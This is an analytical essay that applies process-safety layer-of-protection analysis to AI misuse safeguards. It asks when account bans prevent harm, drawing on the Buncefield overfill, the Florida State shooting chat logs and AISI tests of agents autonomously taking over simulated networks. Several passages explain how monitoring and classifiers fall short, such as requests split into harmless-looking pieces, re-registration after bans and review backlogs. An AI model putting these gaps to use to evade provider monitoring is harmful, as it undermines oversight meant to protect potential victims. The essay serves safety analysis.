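# Account bans and preventive safeguards against AI misuse: when does a ban count as protection?

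## What layer-of-protection analysis counts as protection

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid uses such as fraud, hacking and help with building weapons. Some safeguards act before a harmful answer reaches the user, when the model declines the request or a filter withholds the reply. Others act afterwards, when automated tools and staff review account activity and the company closes, or bans, the accounts of those it catches. A ban clearly penalises a breach of the rules, but it is less clear that it protects anyone, because the user may already have what they wanted by the time the account is closed.

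Chemical engineers face a similar problem in deciding which alarms, valves, walls and fire crews count as protection. They use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a harmful scenario occurs by multiplying the frequency of its starting event by the failure probabilities of the safeguards in its way. Strict rules govern which safeguards they can include. One rule is that a safeguard earns credit for preventing an outcome only if it acts before the outcome occurs.

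The standard book on the method is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a group founded by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The book traces the idea to two earlier publications. In the late 1980s the trade association of American chemical manufacturers recommended "sufficient layers of protection" in a code of practice, and in 1993 CCPS suggested an early form of the method in its guidelines on automation. Neither specified how many layers were sufficient for a given plant, so project teams argued about it, and according to the book the loudest or most persistent person occasionally got their way. During the 1990s several companies developed numerical methods, partly to reduce the number of scenarios that needed a full quantitative risk assessment. They compared their methods at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in 1997, which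 led to the book. CCPS describes layer-of-protection analysis as a streamlined tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates.

### From initiating event to consequence

A scenario in LOPA is a chain with two fixed ends. It begins with an initiating event, such as a mistake by an operator or the failure of an instrument. It ends with a consequence, the outcome that the analysts want to prevent, which they fix before they credit any safeguard. Between the two stand the safeguards. Each has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when someone needs it, from 0 to 1. For a single initiating event the calculation is:

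consequence frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

If the initiating event happens once a year and two safeguards each fail one time in ten, the consequence occurs 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in a hundred years. Analysts assign a PFD of 1 to equipment that doesn't help in the scenario, because multiplying by 1 leaves the result unchanged. Where several events can start the same scenario, they multiply separately for each event and add the results.

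The British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (final version, 2009) adds two kinds of factor to the formula. The first is the probability that the circumstances the scenario needs are present. For example, a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it. The second is the conditional modifier, which is the probability of something outside the safeguards, such as still air or a nearby spark. Analysts then compare the result with a target frequency to decide whether the plant needs another layer of protection.

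### An overfilled petrol tank

That guidance responds to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank before the vapour ignited. An earlier version from 2007, also titled *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, gives a worked example for a similar tank. The depot fills the tank 52 times a year. An operator misjudges the free space once in a hundred fills, and routine cross-checks miss one in ten of these mistakes. The initiating frequency is therefore 52 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.052 a year, or about once in 19 years.

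Two safeguards can keep this mistake from causing an overflow. The first is a gauge that sounds an alarm and an operator who then stops the transfer, and together they fail one time in ten. If they fail, an independent high-level device is meant to shut a valve automatically, and it fails one time in 200. The same scenario can also start if someone opens the wrong valve and sends petrol to a tank that is already nearly full, or if the gauge itself fails.

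| Initiating event | Times a year | PFD of alarm and operator | PFD of automatic shut-off | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged free space | 0.052 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.000026 |
| Petrol sent to the wrong tank | 0.0052 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0000026 |
| Gauge failure | 0.0006 | no credit | 0.005 | 0.000003 |

The overflows add up to 0.0000316 a year, or about one in 32,000 years. (One cell of the guidance's table has 0.017 for the shut-off, but its total fits only 0.005.) Gauge failure, in the bottom row, is 87 times rarer than a misjudged fill, yet it leads to an overflow only about nine times less often. The alarm takes its reading from the gauge, so the rules don't count it as protection when the gauge fails.

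The 2007 example estimates how often an overflow leads to an explosion that kills between two and ten people. It multiplies the overflow frequency by four modifiers, which are the probabilities that nobody notices and stops the overflow (0.6), that the vapour ignites (0.3), that people are close by (0.05), and that the blast kills at least two of them (0.8). The result is 0.00000023 a year, or about once in four million years.

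The figure of 0.6 gives some credit for staff who see or smell the petrol and stop the pump after the spill but before the explosion. It divides the frequency by only 1.7, while the automatic shut-off divides it by 200. The 2009 *Safety and environmental standards* is stricter about such late detection. It counts detecting an overflow as a complete layer only if someone can also stop the flow before the vapour reaches a source of ignition, and it warns that in still air a large cloud can remain explosive for some time after the flow has stopped.

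Many tanks also stand inside a containment wall (a bund, in British usage). The worked example rightly leaves it out because the consequence is an explosion, and a wall that holds back liquid doesn't stop a vapour cloud from forming. If the analysts instead choose polluted groundwater as the consequence, the wall does help prevent it. *All Measures Necessary* (2016), guidance associated with the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), gives failure probabilities of 0.01 to 0.001 for a sound wall that needs no human attention. Where someone has to manage firefighting water or a rainwater drain valve, it suggests 0.1 as the best that most sites can expect. At 0.1, the tank in the example would pollute the ground about once in 316,000 years. But the document also reports a survey in which half the walls failed a test with water, and at a failure probability of 0.5 the tank would pollute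 the ground about once in 63,000 years.

The fire brigade gets no preventive credit against the explosion. According to the 2009 guidance, fire protection systems cannot realistically keep an overflow from igniting and exploding, and they cannot protect the people whom the blast would kill. The same reasoning applies to a brigade that arrives once the depot is burning. It may keep the damage from growing, but the calculation estimates how often the explosion happens, and the brigade does not change that frequency. Even its credit against pollution is doubtful, because the firefighting agents used at Buncefield helped to contaminate ground and surface water. Firefighters used 68 million litres of firewater there, according to SEPA's guidance.

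Engineers distinguish between prevention, which stops the consequence from occurring, and mitigation, which reduces it once it has occurred. In plant practice they often draw the line at the escape of the dangerous material. P2SAC's *Glossary Handout*, from a process safety centre at Purdue University, places preventive barriers before this "loss event" and mitigative barriers after it. On that usage the wall is always mitigation, because it acts after the spill. But if analysts have chosen polluted groundwater as the consequence, they can still give the wall a failure probability, since it acts before the petrol reaches the groundwater. Whether a safeguard counts as prevention therefore depends on which consequence the analysts have chosen.

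### The tests for an independent protection layer

Only some of a plant's safeguards, called independent protection layers, may be included in the multiplication. CCPS defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its undesired consequence, regardless of the initiating event and of what the other layers do. It lists seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. In practice, engineers often reduce these to three tests: a layer must be effective, independent and auditable.

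CEP's *LOPA*, an article in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' magazine, states the effectiveness requirement most directly: layers "actually prevent the consequence of concern when they function as designed". A safeguard that works perfectly still fails this test if its design does not prevent the consequence in question. The same safeguard may therefore count as a layer in one scenario and not in another, as Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* (2018), a note from a safety consultancy, points out.

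Under the 2009 British guidance, an effective layer needs ways to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act in time to control it. A high-level alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs an operator who knows what the alarm means and a valve the operator can close in time.

How soon a safeguard must act can be calculated. The 2007 *Safety and environmental standards* gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic shut-off takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which 40 cubic metres enter and the level rises 8 centimetres, so it must trigger at least 8 centimetres below the rim. The alarm allows the operator another five minutes, during which the level would rise 20 centimetres, so it sounds at 28 centimetres below the rim.

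Suppose the shut-off has failed and the operator needs 30 minutes to stop the flow, the worst case in the guidance's other example. The petrol reaches the rim seven minutes after the alarm sounds, and 460 cubic metres overflow before the flow stops. Although the alarm worked and the operator did the right thing, this layer has a PFD of 1 for preventing the overflow. The remedy would be to set the alarm lower to give the operator more time. Having more time to respond also improves reliability. The 2007 guidance cites CCPS's book for a PFD of 0.1 when an operator has ten minutes to respond, and 0.01 when there are forty.

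Analysts can multiply safeguards' failure probabilities only if the safeguards fail independently. If two alarms each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both fail together one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same gauge, and their failures come from that gauge, they fail together one time in ten, so the second alarm adds no protection. The simplest version of the method therefore doesn't let safeguards share anything, whether sensors, valves or people. Under this rule, Primatech notes, when an operator's mistake starts the scenario, analysts cannot credit a safeguard that relies on the same operator to correct it.

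The independence rule is easy to break by accident. In a University of Michigan teaching exercise on Buncefield (2021), students add an automatic valve closure to the tank, with a hint to connect it to the transmitter that already sends the gauge's reading to the control room. A stuck gauge would then disable both the valve closure and the gauge alarm, so a strict analyst would count them as one layer. Practitioners make such mistakes too. When the British safety regulator reviewed early studies of overfill protection after Buncefield, it found human error rates that were too optimistic and benefits from human tasks that the analysts had counted twice.

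Auditability means that someone can check repeatedly whether the layer still performs as the calculation assumes. This requires regular functional tests for instruments, and drills and records for people. The survey of leaking walls shows why analysts insist on auditability. At a site with walls like those in the survey, an analyst who used the 0.01 figure for a sound wall without checking would have understated the frequency of pollution by a factor of fifty.

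A safeguard must also meet a customary minimum for risk reduction. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a November 2000 draft annex to IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Under the draft, a safeguard qualifies as an independent protection layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90 percent of the time. The two conditions are nearly equivalent, since a safeguard that works nine times in ten has a PFD of 0.1, and multiplying the frequency by 0.1 is a tenfold reduction. A safeguard that works three times in four still divides the frequency by four, but it does not qualify.

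The credit for some safeguards also has a ceiling. The 2009 British guidance, citing the standard, limits the credit for an alarm that runs through a plant's ordinary control system to a factor of ten. Combined with the draft's floor, this means an ordinary alarm gets credit for a factor of ten or, if it falls even slightly short, no credit at all. This is because the method uses conservative, round numbers rather than finer ones that nobody can support with evidence.

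### The safeguards of an AI provider

None of this engineering literature was written with AI in mind, but the structure carries over. The initiating event is a person beginning to use an AI service for a harmful purpose. The consequence is whatever harm the analyst fixes in advance. What drives the scenario is uplift, the increase in the person's chance of causing harm, or in the scale of the harm, that comes from using the AI system. Between the two ends, a provider can place the following safeguards, here in the order in which they act:

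1. Sign-up checks. The provider asks for an email address, a telephone number, a payment card or proof of identity, and may turn away people it has banned before.
2. Refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, so that the model itself does not produce the answer.
3. Real-time blocks. A separate filter examines the request or the answer and withholds a harmful answer or action before the user receives it.
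4. After-the-fact monitoring. Automated tools and human reviewers examine conversations or account activity after the model has delivered its answers.
5. Warning or suspension. The provider tells the user that they have broken the rules, or locks the account for a time.
6. Ban. The provider closes the account. The person may still come back through another one, which is known as re-registration.
7. Referral to police. The provider passes on what it knows about the user, usually because it believes that someone is in danger.

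The analogy is imperfect because misuse is deliberate, whereas the initiating events on a plant are slips and breakdowns whose frequency engineers can estimate from records. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, and a person who loses an account can open a second one. This does not affect the rule about time, but it makes failure probabilities harder to estimate and independence harder to establish, especially where a filter and a ban rely on the same means of detection.

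Sign-up checks, refusals and real-time blocks are easy to place by that rule. They act before the user has the harmful answer, so when they work they come before any harm that depends on it. A referral to police may come before or after an attack. A ban is harder to place. It has the three parts that the British guidance requires of a layer: monitoring detects the misuse, a reviewer or an automatic rule decides what to do, and closing the account is the action. But monitoring starts only after the model has delivered something, which in the tank example means after some petrol has spilled.

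Whether a ban acts before or after the consequence depends on how much help the user has already received and whether the rest of the harm still requires the account. A user who asked one question and got a complete answer loses nothing of value when the account closes, so the ban resembles the fire brigade. If the user needs the model's help every day for a month, a ban may remove nearly all of that help, and it then resembles the shut-off valve.

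## Choosing the point at which harm counts as done

Whether a ban works like the shut-off valve or the fire brigade depends partly on where the analyst ends the scenario. Guidelines from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) let engineers end it with a release of a certain size, an injury or death, environmental damage or a business loss, provided that the company's risk criteria use the same end point. A company that has decided how many deaths a year it will tolerate, for example, cannot compare that number with a count of spills.

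Harm from the misuse of an AI model could count as done when the model delivers the harmful answer, when the user gains a lasting capability, when the attack begins, or when people get hurt. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to prepare an attack on a hospital's computers. The chatbot gives its first harmful answer on day 0, and by day 5 the attacker has a working malicious program. The provider closes the account on day 7. The attack begins on day 9, and on day 12 patients suffer because their doctors cannot open their records.

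| Where harm counts as done | Time to harm | A ban on day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The model delivers the harmful answer | 0 days | comes too late |
| The user gains a lasting capability | 5 days | comes too late |
| The attack begins | 9 days | can prevent it, if the attacker still needs the account |
| People get hurt | 12 days | can prevent it, if the attacker still needs the account |

The provider takes the same action in every row. Whether the ban counts as preventing harm or responding to it depends on when the analyst considers the harm done.

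### Four candidate end points

Delivery of the answer is the easiest point to establish, because the provider's logs record when it happened and nobody has to guess what the user did next. It is also the last moment the provider has full control, much as a plant operator has full control of dangerous material only until it escapes.

But many such answers lead to no harm. A hunter and a murderer can ask the same question about a rifle, and a model often has no way to tell them apart. When a reporter for the American magazine Mother Jones asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about firearms in March 2026 without mentioning any harmful purpose, it gave detailed advice. Counting every such answer as harm is like assuming that every petrol leak ignites. AIChE calls that assumption the easiest to work with, but warns that it can greatly overstate the risk. This end point also makes the speed of a ban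 irrelevant to the first answer, since the ban comes after that answer whether it takes an hour or a year.

A user has gained a lasting capability once they could carry on without the account. This is arguably the right end point for judging bans, because closing the account after that no longer helps. AI companies already use capability to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, whether or not anyone has used it for an attack. The same reasoning can apply to users, at least where the possible harm is very large. Someone who has learned to make a nerve agent can choose when to use it, and few people would want to wait for the attack before saying that something had gone wrong.

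A provider can't observe when a user gains a capability, because it sees what the model wrote but not what the user understood, copied or built. A trained chemist may gain a capability from one answer that a beginner would not gain from a hundred. Many people with a dangerous capability also never use it, so counting harm as done when the user gains the capability still overstates the harm, though by less than counting it when the model delivers the answer.

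The start of an attack is easier to observe. It usually has a date, it is usually a crime, and it leaves traces outside the provider's records. Choosing this point also allows for users who change their minds before they attack. But people can disagree about when an attack starts. A hacker may probe a network for weeks before breaking in, and a fraudster's first message is arguably an attack even if the recipient deletes it. An analyst who stops at the start of the attack also leaves out later defences, such as a bank that blocks a payment or a security team that removes an intruder. In a shooting, the start and the first injury may be seconds apart, so the choice between them hardly matters.

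Counting harm as done when people are injured fits the ultimate purpose of the safeguards and allows comparison with other risks, such as the fatal explosion in the petrol example. Police, doctors and courts record injuries. For fraud or stolen data, the analyst has to define injury more broadly, to include lost money and lost privacy. But this end point requires a longer chain of estimates. In AIChE's scheme, conditional modifiers come into the calculation only when the end point is an impact such as a death, and the petrol example needed four of them to get from an overflow to a fatal explosion. The equivalents for misuse would be the probabilities that the user acts at all, that the plan works, and that the victims' own defences fail. Engineers can draw on experience of how often petrol vapour ignites, but there is much less evidence on how often a person who asks about weapons goes on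 to use one. Each uncertain factor also gives an optimistic analyst another chance to lower the estimated risk.

A provider may prefer a late end point because a ban can then count as prevention at any time between the answer and the injury, and the total excludes users who never act. A more defensible reason is that the later steps are other people's decisions. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument concerns legal liability, but it relies on the same separation between an answer and an attack.

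A critic may prefer an early end point for the opposite reason. If the harm is done once the model delivers its answer, every ban comes too late, and the provider has to rely on refusals and real-time blocks. An early end point also lets outsiders judge a provider by its logs without waiting for an attack. Both positions are defensible, but an analyst can't use both at once, for example by counting the accounts a company closed over questions about weapons and reporting the total as attacks prevented.

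### When a ban comes early enough

Once the analyst has fixed the consequence, the test for a ban has two parts. A ban can prevent the consequence only if

time to ban < time to harm,

where both times run from the first harmful request, and only if losing access stops the remaining steps. Both parts follow from the effectiveness test for protection layers. A ban can fail on time, like the operator who stops the petrol only after the tank has overflowed, but it can also arrive early and still achieve nothing.

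In the hospital example, the ban on day 7 comes before the two later end points, on days 9 and 12, but the attacker has had a working program since day 5. If they need nothing more from the chatbot, the attack goes ahead on day 9 as planned, and the ban should not count as prevention. A ban on day 4 might have left them with a program that didn't work. In practice, a ban therefore has to come before the last request that the attacker cannot do without, which may be well before the attack.

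This makes the dispute over end points less important. A provider that chooses day 12 over day 9 dates the harm three days later, but its ban must still arrive before day 5 to stop anything. As long as the analyst applies both parts of the test, a late end point can't make a late ban count as protection. It can still make the provider look better, because the extra estimates make the harm seem rarer.

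Losing access may also fail to stop an attacker who can switch to another model. Open-weight models are the most troublesome substitutes because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, leaving no account to close. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones on hacking tasks. In 2025 the open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months, and the newer comparison found a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that this result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps in capability since February 2026. A hacker who falls back from the best closed model to an open one loses the difference in capability between them, which may decide whether a difficult attack succeeds but may not matter for an easy one.

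### What a ban can take back

Types of misuse differ in how long the user goes on needing the account, and so in how much a ban can take back.

A ban does not take back the answer from a user who needed only one. It may make the user's next request harder, but that request is a different scenario.

When a user relies on a model's guidance over weeks or months, a ban withholds the guidance the model has not yet given. A teenage boy who stabbed three girls at his school in Finland in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents reported by CNN and cited by Mother Jones. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries. A ban after two months would have cut off the second half of that help. How much difference this would have made depends on when he got the answers that mattered, and many of the queries may well have been repetitive.

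AI agents, which carry out tasks step by step with little supervision, need the account throughout a task. If the provider closes the account while an agent is breaking into a network, the agent stops, and its user may not know how to finish the job or even how far the agent got. A ban can therefore prevent the rest of the operation. But it cannot retrieve data the agent has already copied, so it prevents much less if it comes after the theft. Malicious software that the agent has installed on the victim's machines will also keep running without the account.

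When fraud or propaganda is ongoing, a ban cuts off the text and pictures needed for new messages and articles, but those already sent or published remain. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) handles such partial success badly. The conference paper *Incorporating Consequence Mitigation into LOPA* (2020) explains that the method assumes the consequence does not occur if a layer works. Analysts therefore tend either to ignore a safeguard that only reduces harm or to credit it with preventing all of it. The paper proposes counting two outcomes, a larger one if the safeguard fails and a smaller one if it works.

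Suppose a scam would rob one person a day for 100 days, but the provider closes the account after 30 days and the fraudster doesn't return. The ban reduces the number of victims from 100 to 30. To stay within the ordinary method, an analyst can treat each victim as a separate scenario. The ban then comes too late for the first 30 people but in time for the other 70.

That last condition matters a great deal for this kind of misuse, because a banned user can resume producing output as soon as they open a new account. A specialist who assesses threats of violence told Mother Jones about a perpetrator who got around a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

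### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). His trial will not take place before June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). The details below about his use of ChatGPT come from chat logs that a local television station, WCTV, obtained from the state attorney's office.

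On the day of the attack, the questions spanned about two hours. Orlando Weekly reports that the last request came at 11:54, three minutes before the shooting. Mother Jones, citing WCTV's comparison of the logs with the police timeline, reports that the first victim was shot less than three minutes after the chatbot's last answer. In a statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company identified the account only after learning of the attack, and then gave the police what it had.

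The time between that last exchange and the harm was too short for any human review. An automatic system might just have closed the account within three minutes, but the user already had the answer. Only a refusal or a real-time block could have kept the answer from him. OpenAI responded after people had died, so for preventing this attack, its response counts the same as no ban.

The time to harm is much longer if it is measured from an earlier conversation. It is about two hours from the first of that day's questions, but WLRN (2026), a public radio station, also describes exchanges in the months and days before the attack. Some of the earlier ones included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court. If one of those was the first harmful request, a provider would have had time to review the account and close it. However, a student might ask about the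 trials of school shooters for many reasons, and the question looks different to someone who knows what followed. Because the time to harm in this case can be minutes or months, an analyst has to say which request and which event it is measured between.

An earlier ban might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. The company says this in its own defense, but it also weakens the case for bans, because closing an account takes away little if the user can get the same facts from a search engine. The last answer may have contributed nothing, since it was about a different type of weapon from the handgun that Martin says the gunman fired. The logs show when he got help but not whether he needed it. The widow of one of the men killed, who is suing OpenAI, says the company should have built ChatGPT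 to alert someone when the police may need to investigate, which is a different safeguard from a faster ban.

### Whether agents shorten the time to harm

At Florida State the chatbot only answered questions. An agent can carry out an attack itself, at least on computers, by running commands, reading the results and trying something else when a step fails. That brings the four end points closer together. When someone sends an agent against a network, the model's output is already part of the attack. The user may never acquire a capability of their own, and a beginner doesn't have to spend time learning to hack.

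AI models have become much faster at individual tasks. In tests that AISI reported in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, which might take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. The model was roughly 70 times faster on this one task.

Whole attacks were harder to complete. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can get from a first foothold to full control. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding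 in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from testing three OpenAI models on a much harder network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no weakness planted for the model to find. The run times come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

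| Model | Completed runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successful run | no successful run |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped in any of the runs. If someone had started the model at 6 p.m., the fastest run would have ended before midnight and the median run at about 9:20 the next morning. A provider that reviewed flagged accounts only during office hours would have had almost no time to act. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, the provider would have had the whole next working day.

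The test conditions limit how far these figures apply to real attacks. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limitations. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they also started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login details. This put them roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

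So 15.4 hours is not the full time to harm. A real attacker would usually also need time to get into the network, and perhaps more at the end to steal or destroy something. A security team might notice the intrusion and shut the attacker out. But there are also reasons to expect shorter times. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was little more than a third of its predecessor's. An attacker may also not need the whole network if the valuable data is on one of the first machines the agent reaches.

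How much time an agent saves depends on who is using it. There is no human time for Zero Energy to compare with the model's. The five months that some coverage contrasted with the five-hour run were, as Thesis9 points out, the time AISI spent building the network, not attacking it. Skilled people need around 20 hours for the easier range, so an expert might save a day or two. A person with no training might never have managed the attack alone, so for them the agent cuts the time to harm from indefinite to about a day.

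The range of attacks that agents can complete is growing too. AISI measures it by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The measure shows how much of an attacker's labour a model can replace, but not how fast the model works.

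Agents therefore leave a provider less time to act, but a ban that comes in time can prevent more of the harm. An attacker who is reading instructions can keep reading them after the account closes, whereas closing the account stops an agent eight hours into a 15-hour intrusion. To stop agents in time, a provider has to monitor them as they work and be able to cut them off within hours, day or night. This matters most where other safeguards are weakest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards against hacking, but Thesis9 reports that OpenAI also offers approved security specialists a version that refuses less often, with monitoring still in place. If a specialist misuses that version, or someone steals their login, the model is less likely to refuse harmful requests, so more depends on how quickly OpenAI closes the account.

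## From the first harmful request to a closed account

A provider must notice misuse before it can ban the user, and noticing is only the first step. Suppose a user opens a chatbot account on a Monday morning and asks for help with a program that steals passwords. The model does not refuse and no filter withholds the answer, so the time to ban starts. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, both publicly describe what should happen next.

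### The automated flag

Software examines the request before any person does. The tools OpenAI lists in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude itself. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm while the conversation continues.

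If one of these classifiers detects a likely attempt to write malicious software, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether, which is a real-time block. The same classifiers also help Anthropic decide whether to warn the user or close the account. The block and the ban are therefore not independent safeguards, because a request the classifiers miss may lead to neither.

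A ban can also start with evidence from outside the classifiers. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compares its own records with outside data on attacks, and watches hacker forums and social media. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates real cases of misuse, also mentions tips from intelligence partners, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions reports from users. These sources can expose an account that every classifier missed, but they are probably slower because the user first has to do something that other people notice.

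The classifiers can only be so thorough, because they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or penalising harmless users. They also have trouble judging intent, as OpenAI acknowledges. Someone who asks for the password-stealing program in small pieces, each of which has an ordinary use, may never trigger a flag.

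### Why one flag is seldom enough

A match with a known illegal image is strong evidence by itself, but a flagged question about malicious software is much weaker because students and security researchers ask such questions too. The difference depends mainly on how rare serious misusers are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has ten million users in a week and 100 of them are preparing serious harm. Its classifier flags 95 of them and only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which is still about 10,000 people. If the provider banned everyone it flagged, about 99 of every 100 bans would be mistakes.

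The provider could wait for a second flag. If false alarms were random, only ten of the 10,000 harmless users would trigger another one, compared with 90 of the misusers. But false alarms aren't random, and a novelist writing about a poisoner may trigger the same classifier in chapter after chapter. If half of the harmless users keep triggering it, a second flag helps very little, because 5,000 harmless users will still be flagged along with the 90 misusers.

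| Rule for a ban (invented numbers) | Misusers banned | Harmless users banned | Correct bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two flags, false alarms at random | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two flags, half the false alarms repeat | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

If a classifier's first reading was wrong for a reason that still applies, a second reading from the same classifier adds little.

Providers therefore also look at what the user does over time. OpenAI points out that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation or several conversations. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual exchanges and then searches the summaries for signs of misuse across the whole account. This can reveal, for example, a propaganda campaign in which each post looks like ordinary political writing and only the number of posts is suspicious.

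While a provider waits for a pattern of misuse, the user may keep receiving answers. A password thief who is first flagged on Monday and shows a clear pattern by Thursday could get three more days of help. Waiting for a pattern also misses anyone who needs only one answer.

### Human review

At OpenAI, trained staff then assess the flagged account or conversation. They consider the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They may conclude that the user has broken the rules or might commit violence, refer the case for closer review, or set it aside as low risk. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which weighs the risk against structured criteria. The company may also contact the police. It decided not to do so after reviewing the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

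Once OpenAI has established that a user committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. If it meets that aim, nearly all of the time to ban comes before the decision, and some of it is spent waiting for a reviewer. In the invented example, reading one week's 10,095 flagged cases at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours. Twenty reviewers working 40 hours each could read 4,800 cases, leaving more than 5,000 unread when about 10,000 more arrive the next week.

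OpenAI appears to have this problem in practice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. With such a backlog, a classifier that responds within seconds does not lead to a quick ban. Reviewers can start with the most alarming cases, which helps if the software has ranked them correctly, but the reviewers are there partly because the software makes mistakes in judging this.

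A larger team would shorten the queue, but it would also read more private conversations. The Pulitzer Center reports that Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. In the invented example, about 99 of every 100 people whose chats the reviewers open have done nothing wrong. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and requires them to work within secure systems.

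Some of this exposure happens for reasons unrelated to misuse. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report that people also read ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Those readers are not the staff who enforce the rules, but the report gives an idea of what users type when they assume nobody is looking. A provider that lowers the threshold for a flag to catch misusers sooner shows more of this material to strangers.

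### Warnings and the seven-day threshold

Before it closes an account, a provider can warn the user or restrict what the account can do. OpenAI's guide for developers who build products on its models sets out an unusually specific rule. OpenAI sorts developers' requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, "usually seven days", the organisation loses access to the model.

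OpenAI introduced this rule with GPT-5, and the wording still names only that model, although the guide's sample code now uses a newer one, gpt-6.1-terra. The guide also says that OpenAI may currently block individual users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, but it does not mention hacking there. So the published rule may not cover the password thief, and OpenAI may deal with such a user faster or more slowly than the rule describes.

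The guide does not specify how many requests count as "repeatedly" or when the seven days begin. If they begin with the warning, the total time to a ban is seven days plus the time before the warning, so an organisation warned on day 3 would lose access on day 10.

At its median speed in the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra could have taken control of ten simulated company networks in a week, one after another. A biological weapon takes much longer to make, but a week of questions may cover all the help its maker needs from the model. Blocking high-risk requests during the week therefore matters more than cutting off the user at the end. If every such request returns an error, the user gains little by continuing, but if some get through, the user has seven days to collect the answers.

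The customer may be a company with thousands of users, one of whom is making all the harmful requests. The week-long grace period gives the company time to find that person, while an immediate cut-off would punish everyone else.

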